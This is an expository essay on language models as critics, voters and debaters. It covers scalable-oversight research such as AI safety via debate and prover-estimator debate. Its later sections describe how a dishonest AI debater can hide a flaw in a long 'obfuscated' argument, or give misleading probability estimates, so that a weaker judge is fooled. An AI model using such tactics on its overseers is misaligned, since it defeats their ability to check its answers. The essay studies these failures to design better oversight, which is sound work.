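# Language Models as Critics, and the Value of Structured Disagreement Among Similar Models

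## What critics, votes and debates are

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. People usually ask it a question and take the answer, but they can also give it a question with a proposed answer and ask what is wrong with that answer. Since running a model many times is fairly cheap, they can collect several answers and count how often each one appears, or have several models debate the answers. Researchers have built all of these procedures, mostly to get more reliable answers and partly to help people supervise models whose work is hard to check. The procedures differ in large ways that their names don't show, so it helps to begin with a small piece of code.

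### A function that opens the wrong files

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave programmers short security tasks. One task asked for a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file at that path, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". OpenAI later gave ChatGPT the same task and published the resulting code in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). The function converts the path to an absolute one, meaning a full path from the top of the file system. It then uses Python's startswith() to test whether the text of that path begins with "/safedir", and raises an error if it doesn't.

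This solution looks right but lets through two kinds of path that it should block. It does handle "..", the notation for "one directory up", because the conversion turns "/safedir/../etc/passwd" into "/etc/passwd", which fails the test. But "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" passes because it begins with the characters "/safedir", even though it is in a different directory. A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, also gets through because it can sit inside "/safedir" and point to a file outside it. Perry and colleagues counted a solution as secure only if it stopped both ".." and symbolic links, so by their grading this one is partially secure at best.

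ChatGPT acted here as a *generator*: a model that produces an answer from the question alone. Its output is the function.

A *verifier* is a model that receives a question and a proposed answer and only accepts or rejects the answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, write this as V(x, r), where x is the problem, r is the response, and V is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The verifiers they study write out some reasoning first, but only the verdict counts. For the "/safedir" function, the correct output is 0, from which a programmer can learn that something is wrong but not where.

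A *critic* receives the same two inputs as a verifier and describes the faults it finds. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the critic attaches each comment to a quoted passage of the answer. For the "/safedir" function, it commented on the startswith() line. It described the check as insecure because users could get around it "with symlinks or by naming directories similarly", and it recommended the Python function commonpath() or a more robust method.

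A critique is also model output, and it can be partly wrong. The critic here was right about both faults, but the remedy it named, commonpath(), fixes only the first. According to the Python documentation's *os.path* page, commonpath() finds the longest sub-path that two paths share, so it compares whole directory names, and "/safedir_old" and "/safedir" share only the root. But the generator's code makes paths absolute with abspath(), which cleans up the text of a path without resolving symbolic links. Resolving them takes a different function, realpath(). A programmer who only swapped in commonpath() would still have a function that follows a link out of "/safedir".

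The fault in this small example also occurs in real software. In July 2025 the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published two entries on a server that gives AI models access to files through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* (NVD, 2025) concerns access to unintended files whose path shares a prefix with an allowed directory, and *CVE-2025-53109* (NVD, 2025) involves following links. Six months later, *File CVE-2026-1703.patch of Package python-pip.42577* (Larson, 2026) replaced a character-by-character path comparison with commonpath() in pip, the standard installer for Python packages.

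### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a verifier reads 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong. The counts below are invented.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The *true positive rate* is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, here 54 out of 60, or 90%. The *true negative rate* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 28 out of 40, or 70%. Both rates matter, because a verifier that accepts every answer has a perfect true positive rate but rejects no wrong answers.

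Work on critics uses a different pair of measures. *Recall* is the share of real faults that the critic reports, and *precision* is the share of reported faults that are real. If each rejection in the table counts as one reported fault, recall is 28 out of 40, or 70%, and precision is 28 out of 34, or about 82%. Recall here is the same as the true negative rate. The names differ because "positive" means a right answer for verifiers and a fault for critics.

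Precision behaves differently from the other three, because it depends on how many wrong answers there were to begin with. Write w for the share of answers that are wrong, TPR for the true positive rate and TNR for the true negative rate. Then

precision = (TNR × w) / (TNR × w + (1 − TPR) × (1 − w)).

With w at 0.4, this gives the 82% above. If the same verifier checks 100 answers from a better generator, 90 right and 10 wrong, then at unchanged rates it rejects 7 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones. Its precision drops to 7 out of 16, or 44%, so most of its rejections are now mistaken even though the verifier has not become worse.

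It is natural to measure a critic's recall and precision by individual fault, since one answer can contain several. The "/safedir" function has two faults, so a critic that reported both and made up a third would have a recall of 2 out of 2 and a precision of 2 out of 3. McAleese and colleagues asked human raters similar questions: whether a critique caught a particular known bug, whether it left out any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained hallucinated bugs (faults that don't exist) or nitpicks. Nitpicks are an awkward case for precision because the fault may be real but not worth anybody's time.

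The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. Zhou and colleagues measure how well a model produces answers by its pass rate, the probability that it solves a given problem on one attempt. A model can score higher at judging than at solving without being any good at judging. When right and wrong answers are equally common, random guessing gets half of all accept-or-reject decisions right, but it solves almost no open-ended problems.

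### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement has one generator and one critic. The generator writes a function, and the critic comments on it. Then a programmer, the generator on a second attempt, or a *judge* has to act on the comments. A judge is a person or model that decides between answers after reading the arguments. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes automated code review at OpenAI, AI systems produce code faster than people can thoroughly check it, so another model has to do some of the checking.

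In a majority vote, several models answer a question separately, or one model answers it several times (its answers vary because models normally pick their words partly at random), and the most common answer wins. No critic is needed. Voting suits questions whose answers can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two Python functions rarely match character for character, so on the "/safedir" task the models would have to vote on something narrower, such as whether a given function is safe.

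In *round-table debate* several models answer, read one another's answers and reasons, revise, and then usually vote. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, mostly run three copies of one model for two rounds. Each copy first answers alone. The program then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated response, a step it can repeat any number of times. In one example, two copies count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first copy correctly answers 595, and the second answers 225. After they read each other's working, the first keeps its answer and the second changes its answer to 560. After another round, the second also answers 595.

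In *judged debate*, two debaters defend opposite answers before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced it as a zero-sum game. Both debaters see the question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of any of this beforehand. The debaters have to find the claims that matter, and the judge only has to weigh the latest one at each step.

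In the original game the debaters choose their own answers, and may even choose the same one. Later experimenters often assign the sides, as in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for one answer before the judge. A judge might do better after a debate simply because a knowledgeable party has explained the question. Consultancy also includes an explanation but has no opponent, so a difference between the two is better evidence that the opponent matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) makes this comparison for both human judges and weaker models acting as judges.

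### One word for two procedures

Round-table debate and judged debate have different aims. In a round table, the models pool what they know to try to reach the right answer. A judged debate is meant to help a judge who is weaker than the debaters. It can succeed even if both debaters know the right answer from the start, because success depends on whether the judge ends up knowing it. A round table is therefore best compared with a plain vote among the same models, and a judged debate with consultancy and with the judge working alone.

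So if one fails, we learn little about the other. Even if round tables turned out to be no better than votes, a person who can't read Python might still benefit from hearing two models argue over the "/safedir" function. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) makes this distinction explicitly and puts "debate" in quotation marks when referring to the round-table kind. The phrase "multi-agent debate" most often refers to round tables, but *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) includes a prompt that mixes the two kinds. It assigns each debater an answer to defend before a judge, but it also tells the debaters to adopt each other's valid points and converge on the best-supported conclusion, as they would in a round table.

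*Assigned dissent* comes from a model told to oppose, whatever it would have answered itself. *Held dissent* comes from a model that reached a different answer on its own. If a user orders a model to argue that the "/safedir" function is unsafe, the model will argue this whether or not the function is unsafe. If a second model has worked through the task alone and concluded that the path check needs realpath(), its objection is some evidence that the check is faulty. Elasky and colleagues let their critic choose whether to agree with the proposed answer, so it was not ordered to oppose. However, a critic that reads the answer before judging it has not reached its view on its own.

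### Two ways of ending up in agreement

People who write about groups of models often say that the models "converge". This can mean either of two things.

*Similarity* is the tendency of separately run models to give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, before they see each other's work. Three models asked for the "/safedir" function in separate sessions may all write startswith(), perhaps because they learned from much the same code. *Conformity* is a model's move towards its peers' answers after it has read them. Suppose one of the three had used realpath() and a proper comparison of directories, then read the other two functions and switched to startswith(). The final answers would be the same as in the first example, but the procedure would have lost a correct answer. Conformity can also correct an error, as in the gem problem, where the copy that changed its answer had been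 wrong.

Conformity and similarity have different remedies. Hiding the models' answers from one another prevents conformity but does not make the models less similar. Reducing similarity requires models that differ in some useful respect, such as their training or the tools they can use.

Similarity among models also determines how much information their votes carry. Models have *correlated errors* when they get the same questions wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent. The *effective number of votes* for a panel with correlated errors is the number of independent voters that would provide as much information. For nine models of the same quality, that number is nine if they are independent and one if they always give the same answer, and real panels can fall anywhere in between. The worst case is *wrong unanimity*, in which every model gives the same wrong answer,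 so no method of counting votes can recover the right one.

### Three positions and what divides them

Advocates of critics hold that extra effort is often better used looking for faults in a proposed answer than producing another one. Advocates of debate hold that even models that mostly think alike can improve a decision, as long as a procedure makes them disagree and defend what they say. Advocates of voting hold that several models are valuable because they give separate answers, so one should keep the models apart and count their answers.

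A person can hold more than one of these views, for instance by wanting critics for code and votes for arithmetic. But they recommend different ways to spend the same computing budget, and they part on five questions:

1. Is finding a fault easier than producing a right answer? The case for critics leans heavily on a yes. If the answer is no, the money for a critic might as well buy another attempt.
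2. Can similar models catch each other's errors? A critic that shares the generator's blind spot about symbolic links will pass the "/safedir" function. Voters that share it will pass the function unanimously.
3. What happens to disagreement once models read one another? Advocates of argument expect the better reasons to win, while advocates of voting suspect that the majority wins whatever its reasons.
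4. Does assigned opposition help a judge find the truth? A debater with orders to defend a wrong answer may force the other side to produce its evidence, or may simply talk the judge into the wrong answer.
5. Do the faults critics find outweigh their false alarms? A model that someone has asked to find faults can find them in sound work too, and a false alarm costs a reader's time or, worse, persuades a generator to abandon an answer that was right.

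## The case for using models as critics

In July 2025 Terence Tao, a mathematician who uses language models in research, argued in three posts on Mathstodon that many proposed uses of AI have it build things when it is better suited to finding flaws in them. Tao (2025) borrowed two terms from cybersecurity, where a *blue team* builds a secure system and a *red team* looks for ways to break into it. In the opening post, excerpted in a security newsletter (the grugq, 2025), Tao described these tasks as mirror images. What a blue team builds is only as strong as its weakest part. A house with a locked door and an open window isn't secure, and the lock may even do harm by making the owner feel safe. Red-team findings add up, so if one inspector finds the open window and another finds only a loose hinge, the owner gains from both reports.

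Tao concluded that an unreliable contributor can be more useful on the red team. People mostly want models to write code or text, but because models are unreliable and opaque, it may be better to have them criticise human experts' work rather than replace it.

The argument applies well beyond security. In software, the blue team writes code and the red team tests it. In mathematics, one person proposes speculative ideas and another checks them for errors and explains why the approach may not work. Tao calls these people optimists and pessimists, and finds that the strongest collaborations have roughly equal numbers of each. A proof also has weak links. In a talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao pointed out that one unreliable collaborator can invalidate a whole proof by getting a key step wrong if nobody else reviews it.

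Tao's argument fits work in which every part has to be right. Some systems need only one part to hold. For example, a corridor with several locked doors, one behind another, is as secure as its strongest door.

### The arithmetic of steps and reviewers

If an argument has ten steps, and each is right with probability 0.95 independently of the others, the probability that every step is right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If five reviewers each have a 0.4 probability of catching a particular fault, again independently, the probability that all five miss it is 0.6^5, or about 8%. At least one of them therefore catches it about 92% of the time, although each reviewer misses it more often than not.

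If each of n steps is right with probability p, all of them are right with probability p^n, which falls as n grows. If each of k reviewers catches a fault with probability q, at least one of them catches it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k, which rises as k grows. Without reviewers, each step of a ten-step argument would have to be right about 99.2% of the time for the whole argument to be right 92% of the time.

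If the five reviewers read the whole argument, and its author correctly fixes every error they find without adding new ones, the chance that a given step is still wrong drops from 5% to about 0.4%. The chance that the whole argument is right rises from 60% to about 96%.

All this depends on the reviewers being independent. If all five catch exactly the same faults, the panel does no better than one reviewer, at 40%, and models do share blind spots to some degree. It also depends on having somebody who can tell true reports from false ones. Suppose the author understands only half of all faults when a reviewer points them out. Then the 92% falls to 46%, and adding more reviewers cannot raise it above 50%.

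Finally, each report has to be quick to check. If each of the five reviewers also sends in four false reports, the author receives 20 false reports and, on average, two true reports of the one real fault. At ten minutes each, reading them takes over three and a half hours. That is worthwhile if rechecking the argument from scratch would take a week, but not if it would take an hour. The case for using models as critics therefore depends partly on how many false alarms they raise in practice.

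The comparison between steps and reviewers also makes critics look a little better than they should. Five independent attempts at the ten-step argument would have about a 99% chance of including at least one that is entirely right, so combining unreliable generators also helps, as long as somebody can pick out the right attempt. But to confirm that an attempt is right, a person has to check all ten steps, while a critic's report points to one. Tao's asymmetry is therefore largely a claim about how much work checking takes, and it's an empirical question whether models find faults more easily than they avoid them.

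### Skills that people keep

Tao later gave another reason for using AI as a critic, which would hold even if models were reliable. The mathematician Ann Dooms reported it in a 2026 column for the newspaper De Tijd, after inviting Tao to discuss AI in education. Tao compared mental effort with physical effort. Cars let people get through the day while hardly moving, and people now go to fitness centres to make up for it. AI is making thinking optional in much the same way, which can lead to what Tao calls *deskilling*. People who always leave the thinking to AI may do better at first, but they get less practice in judgement and in coping with failure, and may end up unable even to begin a task without help.

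A person who builds something and uses AI as a critic keeps practising. Someone who lets AI build it has to be the red team, and according to Tao, that role requires someone who can fully evaluate and refine the result. Practice also maintains the competent filter that the arithmetic above requires, because an author who has stopped writing proofs will eventually have trouble telling good objections to a proof from bad ones.

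In *Should You Use AI for a Task?* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier distinguishes "work" tasks, which people do for the product, from "gym" tasks, which they do for the exercise. Students' policy memos are gym tasks because the world doesn't need more memos and the students need the practice of writing them. In *How I use AI on this blog* (2026), the programmer Giles Thomas gives the working rule that "AIs identify problems and I fix them myself." Thomas presents this rule as a consequence of the blog's purpose, not as a moral stand.

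Dooms's column rests on an analogy and doesn't measure how much skill people lose. Its point about skills also applies only when a person would otherwise do the building. When OpenAI's critic comments on code that ChatGPT wrote, the arithmetic still applies but the point about skills doesn't, because no programmer is getting practice at writing code.

Tao doesn't treat the rule as absolute either. *Two more apps* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, explains why it was reasonable to let a coding agent build some apps that illustrate mathematics and astronomy. An occasional error in the apps does little harm, nobody will build on their code, and they run without access to files or the internet. Nobody else was doing the work, and JavaScript is, in Tao's words, "a tertiary skill for me at best". Tao still writes Lean and Python by hand to stay in practice, and warns against unrestricted use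 where these conditions don't hold. Even when an agent is used to build something, some of the benefit can come from the faults it finds. Hingel (2026), in *Terence Tao revives 1999 Java applets with AI coding agents*, reports that an agent converting about two dozen of Tao's applets from 1999 to JavaScript found two bugs in the original code that Tao hadn't known about.

### The objection from AI-generated proofs

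Tao's 2025 argument started from the premise that models are unreliable, which has held up poorly. In September 2024, Tao compared working with an OpenAI model to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. By March 2026, Tao considered AI ready for regular use in mathematics, according to OpenAI Academy's *Terence Tao* (2026). In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) still thought that deep conjectures were out of reach for a fully autonomous AI, but that soon stopped being true.

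In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof, found by its model Claude, that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into one number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables also differ only in their signs. There is a fast method for computing the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent.

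Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds. Anthropic's result is that computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) additions and multiplications, where Ω means "at least some constant times". A fixed power n^k equals exp(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for every k, so the number of operations outgrows every polynomial. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but settles the same question.

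Days earlier, Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. If models can do this, why restrict them to commenting on human work?

These generators did have a critic, Lean, which isn't a language model. Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check whether each step follows. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 73,000 lines of Lean accompany Anthropic's 70-page paper. No human mathematician had checked the proof when Anthropic released it, so finding faulty steps had been left to Lean. The Riemann proof runs to 17.4 million lines, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Nobody will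 read that many lines for errors, but the Lean community expressed full confidence in the proof after computer checks, according to *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (News Made Clear, 2026).

A proof checker comes close to meeting all the assumptions in the arithmetic. It rejects any step that doesn't follow, so one checker is enough and independence hardly matters. No expert has to filter its rejections. A generator can then fail thousands of times with little harm, because its bad attempts never reach a reader.

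A large release of mathematics by OpenAI in October 2026 allows a rough comparison between papers with and without code for Lean, a proof checker. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, the release contained 722 papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. By mid-November OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, all from the roughly 400 without Lean code. That is a small share, but Aaronson observed in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs when they were released, so more errors may turn up as people read them.

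Klowden and Tao had already allowed for this case. They consider AI relatively safe for reviewing human work, and unsafe for building only where the result is "beyond the ability" of the red team to verify. They say this team could include proof assistants such as Lean. The VP ≠ VNP proofs fit this rule.

The reply does change the position. The 2025 reason for keeping models off the blue team was that they built badly. Under the 2026 version, models might build very well, but they should build only what some reviewer can check. Errors still compound as generators improve, because people give them longer tasks. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, a ten-step argument is entirely right 99% of the time, but a thousand-step argument is entirely right only 37% of the time.

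### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Lean checks that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement is the one people meant. Klowden and Tao illustrate this with Fermat's last theorem, the theorem that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. The unstated assumption is that the natural numbers start at 1. An AI that allowed zero could use 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3 to produce a formally certified proof that the theorem is false.

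This slip is easy to make in practice. The Xena post shows a definition, labelled as Fermat's last theorem, that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement but that is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero. Any mathematician who knows Lean would notice this in a two-line definition. But the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on around 5,600 lines of essential definitions, many of them generated by AI. The post also counts 290 results in OpenAI's release as having Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

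Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, also attributes the problem to the translation into Lean rather than to bugs in Lean itself. Such bugs do occur, and the Xena post mentions one that affected the soundness of Lean's checks. Klowden and Tao add that somebody could maliciously make a subtle change to a definition in a standard library, and every proof that relied on it would then be about something else.

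Other limits have eased quickly. Klowden and Tao estimated that formalising a proof took five to ten times as long as writing it. By September, Claude had formalised a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days, as Udinmwen reported in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026). But the Xena post describes running out of memory while rechecking the result, and needing a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

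A proof checker leaves the critic much less to do. Nobody has to search 73,000 lines for a bad step, but a critic can still check whether a definition was supposed to include zero, which Lean can't do.

Mathematicians also want more from a proof than correctness. Klowden and Tao write about a proof's "smell", the impression that experienced readers form before checking the details. A good proof shows these readers where the difficulty lies and which idea overcomes it. A model trained only for formal correctness could produce what Klowden and Tao call "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but teach readers very little. OpenAI's October release included a Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that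 it read like the work of someone on psychedelics.

### Work that has no proof checker

Even in mathematics, much of the work can't be checked in Lean. Klowden and Tao mention heuristics, the reasons for pursuing a result and the choice of a proof strategy, all of which are harder to verify automatically than a deduction. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tao argued for a semi-formal language to capture the way scientists talk to each other. Such a language might one day let machines check part of this reasoning.

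Outside mathematics, usually nobody can specify what would make a piece of work correct, whether it is a policy memo, a medical diagnosis or the design of an experiment. A program can check whether the memo's figures add up, but not whether its author overlooked the most important objection. For tasks like these, Klowden and Tao's rule sets the limit at what human reviewers can judge, and a model that points out a possible fault may help them judge more.

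Code falls in between. Tests check only the inputs that somebody thought of. A formal proof can cover every input, but only relative to a specification, which can contain the same mistake as the code. For the "/safedir" function, a programmer might specify that the absolute path must begin with the characters "/safedir". The function meets that specification, so a proof checker would certify it despite both of its faults. A critic that mentions symbolic links is useful here because the specification omits them.

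## The case for making similar models argue against each other

A critic doesn't help if it approves a faulty answer, and similar models may miss the same flaw. Suppose a programmer asks two copies of one model whether the "/safedir" function is safe, and both answer yes, perhaps because both checked only that it handles "..". A third copy would probably give the same answer. Advocates of debate would instead tell one copy to argue that the function is unsafe, and have someone judge the argument.

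### Two copies with one answer

Call "safe" answer A and "unsafe" answer B. Both copies answered A, and the second copy now has to defend B.

If A is wrong, as it is here, the second copy is pushed to look for a path that gets past the check, which neither copy had done before. A model that tries a few odd directory names may well find "/safedir_old/passwords.txt", and the judge can run the function on that path and see it return the file. The model may already have had the relevant knowledge, but the original question didn't prompt it to search for a counterexample.

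If A is right, say because the function uses realpath() and compares whole directory names, the second copy still has to produce an objection. It might claim that a symbolic link inside "/safedir" passes the check. The first copy can reply that realpath() resolves links before the comparison, and the judge can confirm this in a few minutes by creating a link and testing it.

The second copy's opposition is assigned dissent, so the bare fact that it argues for B tells the judge nothing. The debate is informative only if B wins more often when B is true. Let w be the probability that A is wrong. Let s be the probability that the judge sides with B when A is wrong, and m the probability that the judge sides with B when A is right. Accepting A without a debate gives the right answer with probability 1 − w. Holding the debate gives it with probability (1 − w)(1 − m) + ws, which is higher only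 if

s / m > (1 − w) / w.

For a debate to be worth holding when the copies' shared answer is wrong 20% of the time, B has to win more than four times as often when it is true as when it is false. If the shared answer is wrong only 5% of the time, B has to win more than 19 times as often. So as the models improve, the judge must be harder to fool.

The quantity s depends on the advocate's ability to find the flaw and the judge's ability to recognise it. If the advocate finds the flaw half the time and the judge recognises 90% of the flaws it finds, s is 45%. With w at 20%, the debate helps on balance only if the judge accepts fewer than about 11% of bad objections. An advocate with no knowledge of symbolic links won't find that hole, however firmly it is prompted to look.

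We can expect B to do better when it is true because, as Heckett and Conitzer (2025) argue in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, the right side usually has more and better arguments available, even if the debaters had no stake in the matter beforehand. In their example, a politician asks two economists whether past rises in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 historical cases, 32 favour one side and 8 the other, but the politician only has time to check four cases from each economist. Both economists can supply four, so the politician can't tell who is right just from the fact that each has four examples.

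The politician can get around this with an arbitrary rule, such as preferring countries with seven-letter names, because the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have one that fits. In a simplified version, the politician ranks all the cases at random and sides with whoever can name the highest one. The better-supported side, with 32 of the 40 cases, then wins 80% of the time. This works only because the politician checks every case and an economist who submits a false one loses at once. Otherwise, both economists could invent as many cases as they liked.

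### A game for training honest models

Irving and colleagues meant their debate game mainly as a way to train models. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to win more often. The two debaters can be one model playing against itself, as Go programs do. Irving and colleagues want them to be about equally strong, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute, and two copies of the same model are equally strong by construction. Similarity makes extra votes less informative, but it is an advantage here, at least as far as ability goes. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the model's opening answer, which the earlier debates will have shaped.

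In this version, both copies may give the same answer, A, so neither has to defend a falsehood. But if A is wrong and one copy can show it, that copy wins by answering B, so training rewards looking for errors. Telling a copy to defend B is a cruder way to get the same search without training.

A short debate can settle a large question because the debaters keep narrowing it down. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose a debater claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. It has to give separate counts for 1 to 50 and 51 to 100. The true counts are 15 and 10, so to reach 26 it must misstate at least one, and it gives 11 for the upper half. Its opponent points to that half, and the debater has to split it again. After a few more rounds they disagree about a single number, 91, which the debater counted as prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and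 declares the opponent the winner. Since every round halves the range, a range a million times larger would need only about 20 more rounds.

The proposal's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They illustrate it with a debate about a photo that the judge can't see. The honest debater says the photo shows a cat and that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar, defending "dog", says the green is a blade of grass. If it were, there should be more green above or below the rectangle, so the liar needs another explanation for why there isn't.

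They also tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of an image. With randomly chosen pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, one player defended the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could choose the most effective false digit. That fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, so making debaters state their position first matters a good deal. Like the economists, though, these players couldn't fake their evidence, because they could only reveal real pixels.

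### What the complexity theory says

The theoretical case replaces the human judge with a computer program limited to polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, the program can answer the questions in a class called P. If a powerful model gives it a solution to check, it can handle the questions in NP, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution.

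With two opposed debaters, the judge can also settle whether some opening statement survives every possible reply. Each extra round extends this to questions with one more layer of reply. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, and their proof assumes debaters that have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

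The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. If the computation has about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step is in dispute and three more to check it. This result again assumes all-powerful debaters, which turned out to be the weak point.

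### Errors that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent could always point to the false half because it knew the true counts. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found that a dishonest debater can remove this advantage. In their debates between people on physics questions, dishonest debaters could often build long arguments with a fatal error somewhere, without either side knowing where. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

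A debater starts with an answer to defend and picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

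Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published the two primes, but a fast test that doesn't find them can still show that the number isn't prime. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factors below some number and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements must be false. But the halving that exposed the false count of primes fails here, because a debater that could identify the false statement at every further split could use its own answers to factor the number.

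Making the debaters equally strong doesn't help with this problem. Two copies of a model may both know that A is wrong, but the copy defending B may be unable to show it. It can insist that the long argument for A contains a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is sound. Checking a few steps rarely settles the matter. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

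Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA example would fool anyone for long, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard and stop treating a failure to find factors as evidence. They found no similar warning sign in the physics arguments. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for somebody to find a flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion would be wrong only if it had many flaws.

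*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes the first approach. In its protocols, the honest side needs only polynomial effort, even against a liar that uses exponentially more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be impossibly long even when the model's own reasoning is short.

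### Making the critic estimate instead of point

Robustness is the basis of the protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed. In ordinary recursive debate the opponent has to point to the false subclaim. In prover-estimator debate it only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim at issue is true. The prover earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from that probability.
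2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the last three steps on that subclaim until a person can judge what remains.

The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error if it named the direction of the error correctly, and loses the same amount if it didn't. It also earns smaller rewards along the way for finding inconsistencies in the estimator's answers, such as a probability for a claim that conflicts with the probabilities given to its subclaims.

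Suppose a prover defends the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime by dividing the numbers from 2 up to the square root of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claiming, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one range does contain a factor, but neither side has any idea which. The estimator assigns a 0% chance to the number being prime and a 90% chance to each range containing no factor. These probabilities are consistent because exactly one of the ten claims about the ranges is false.

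The prover now has to choose a range and a direction. If it says that 90% is too low and somebody could check the range directly, it would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero, so the prover gains nothing on average by lying, even though nobody has found the factor.

### What the protocol assumes

The same trick can defeat a true argument. Suppose an honest prover presents a proof with ten necessary steps, all of them right. A dishonest estimator claims that exactly one step is wrong but that it can't tell which, so it gives each step a 90% chance of being right. Each figure is only ten percentage points too low, but together with the claim that one step is wrong, they imply that the proof is certainly unsound.

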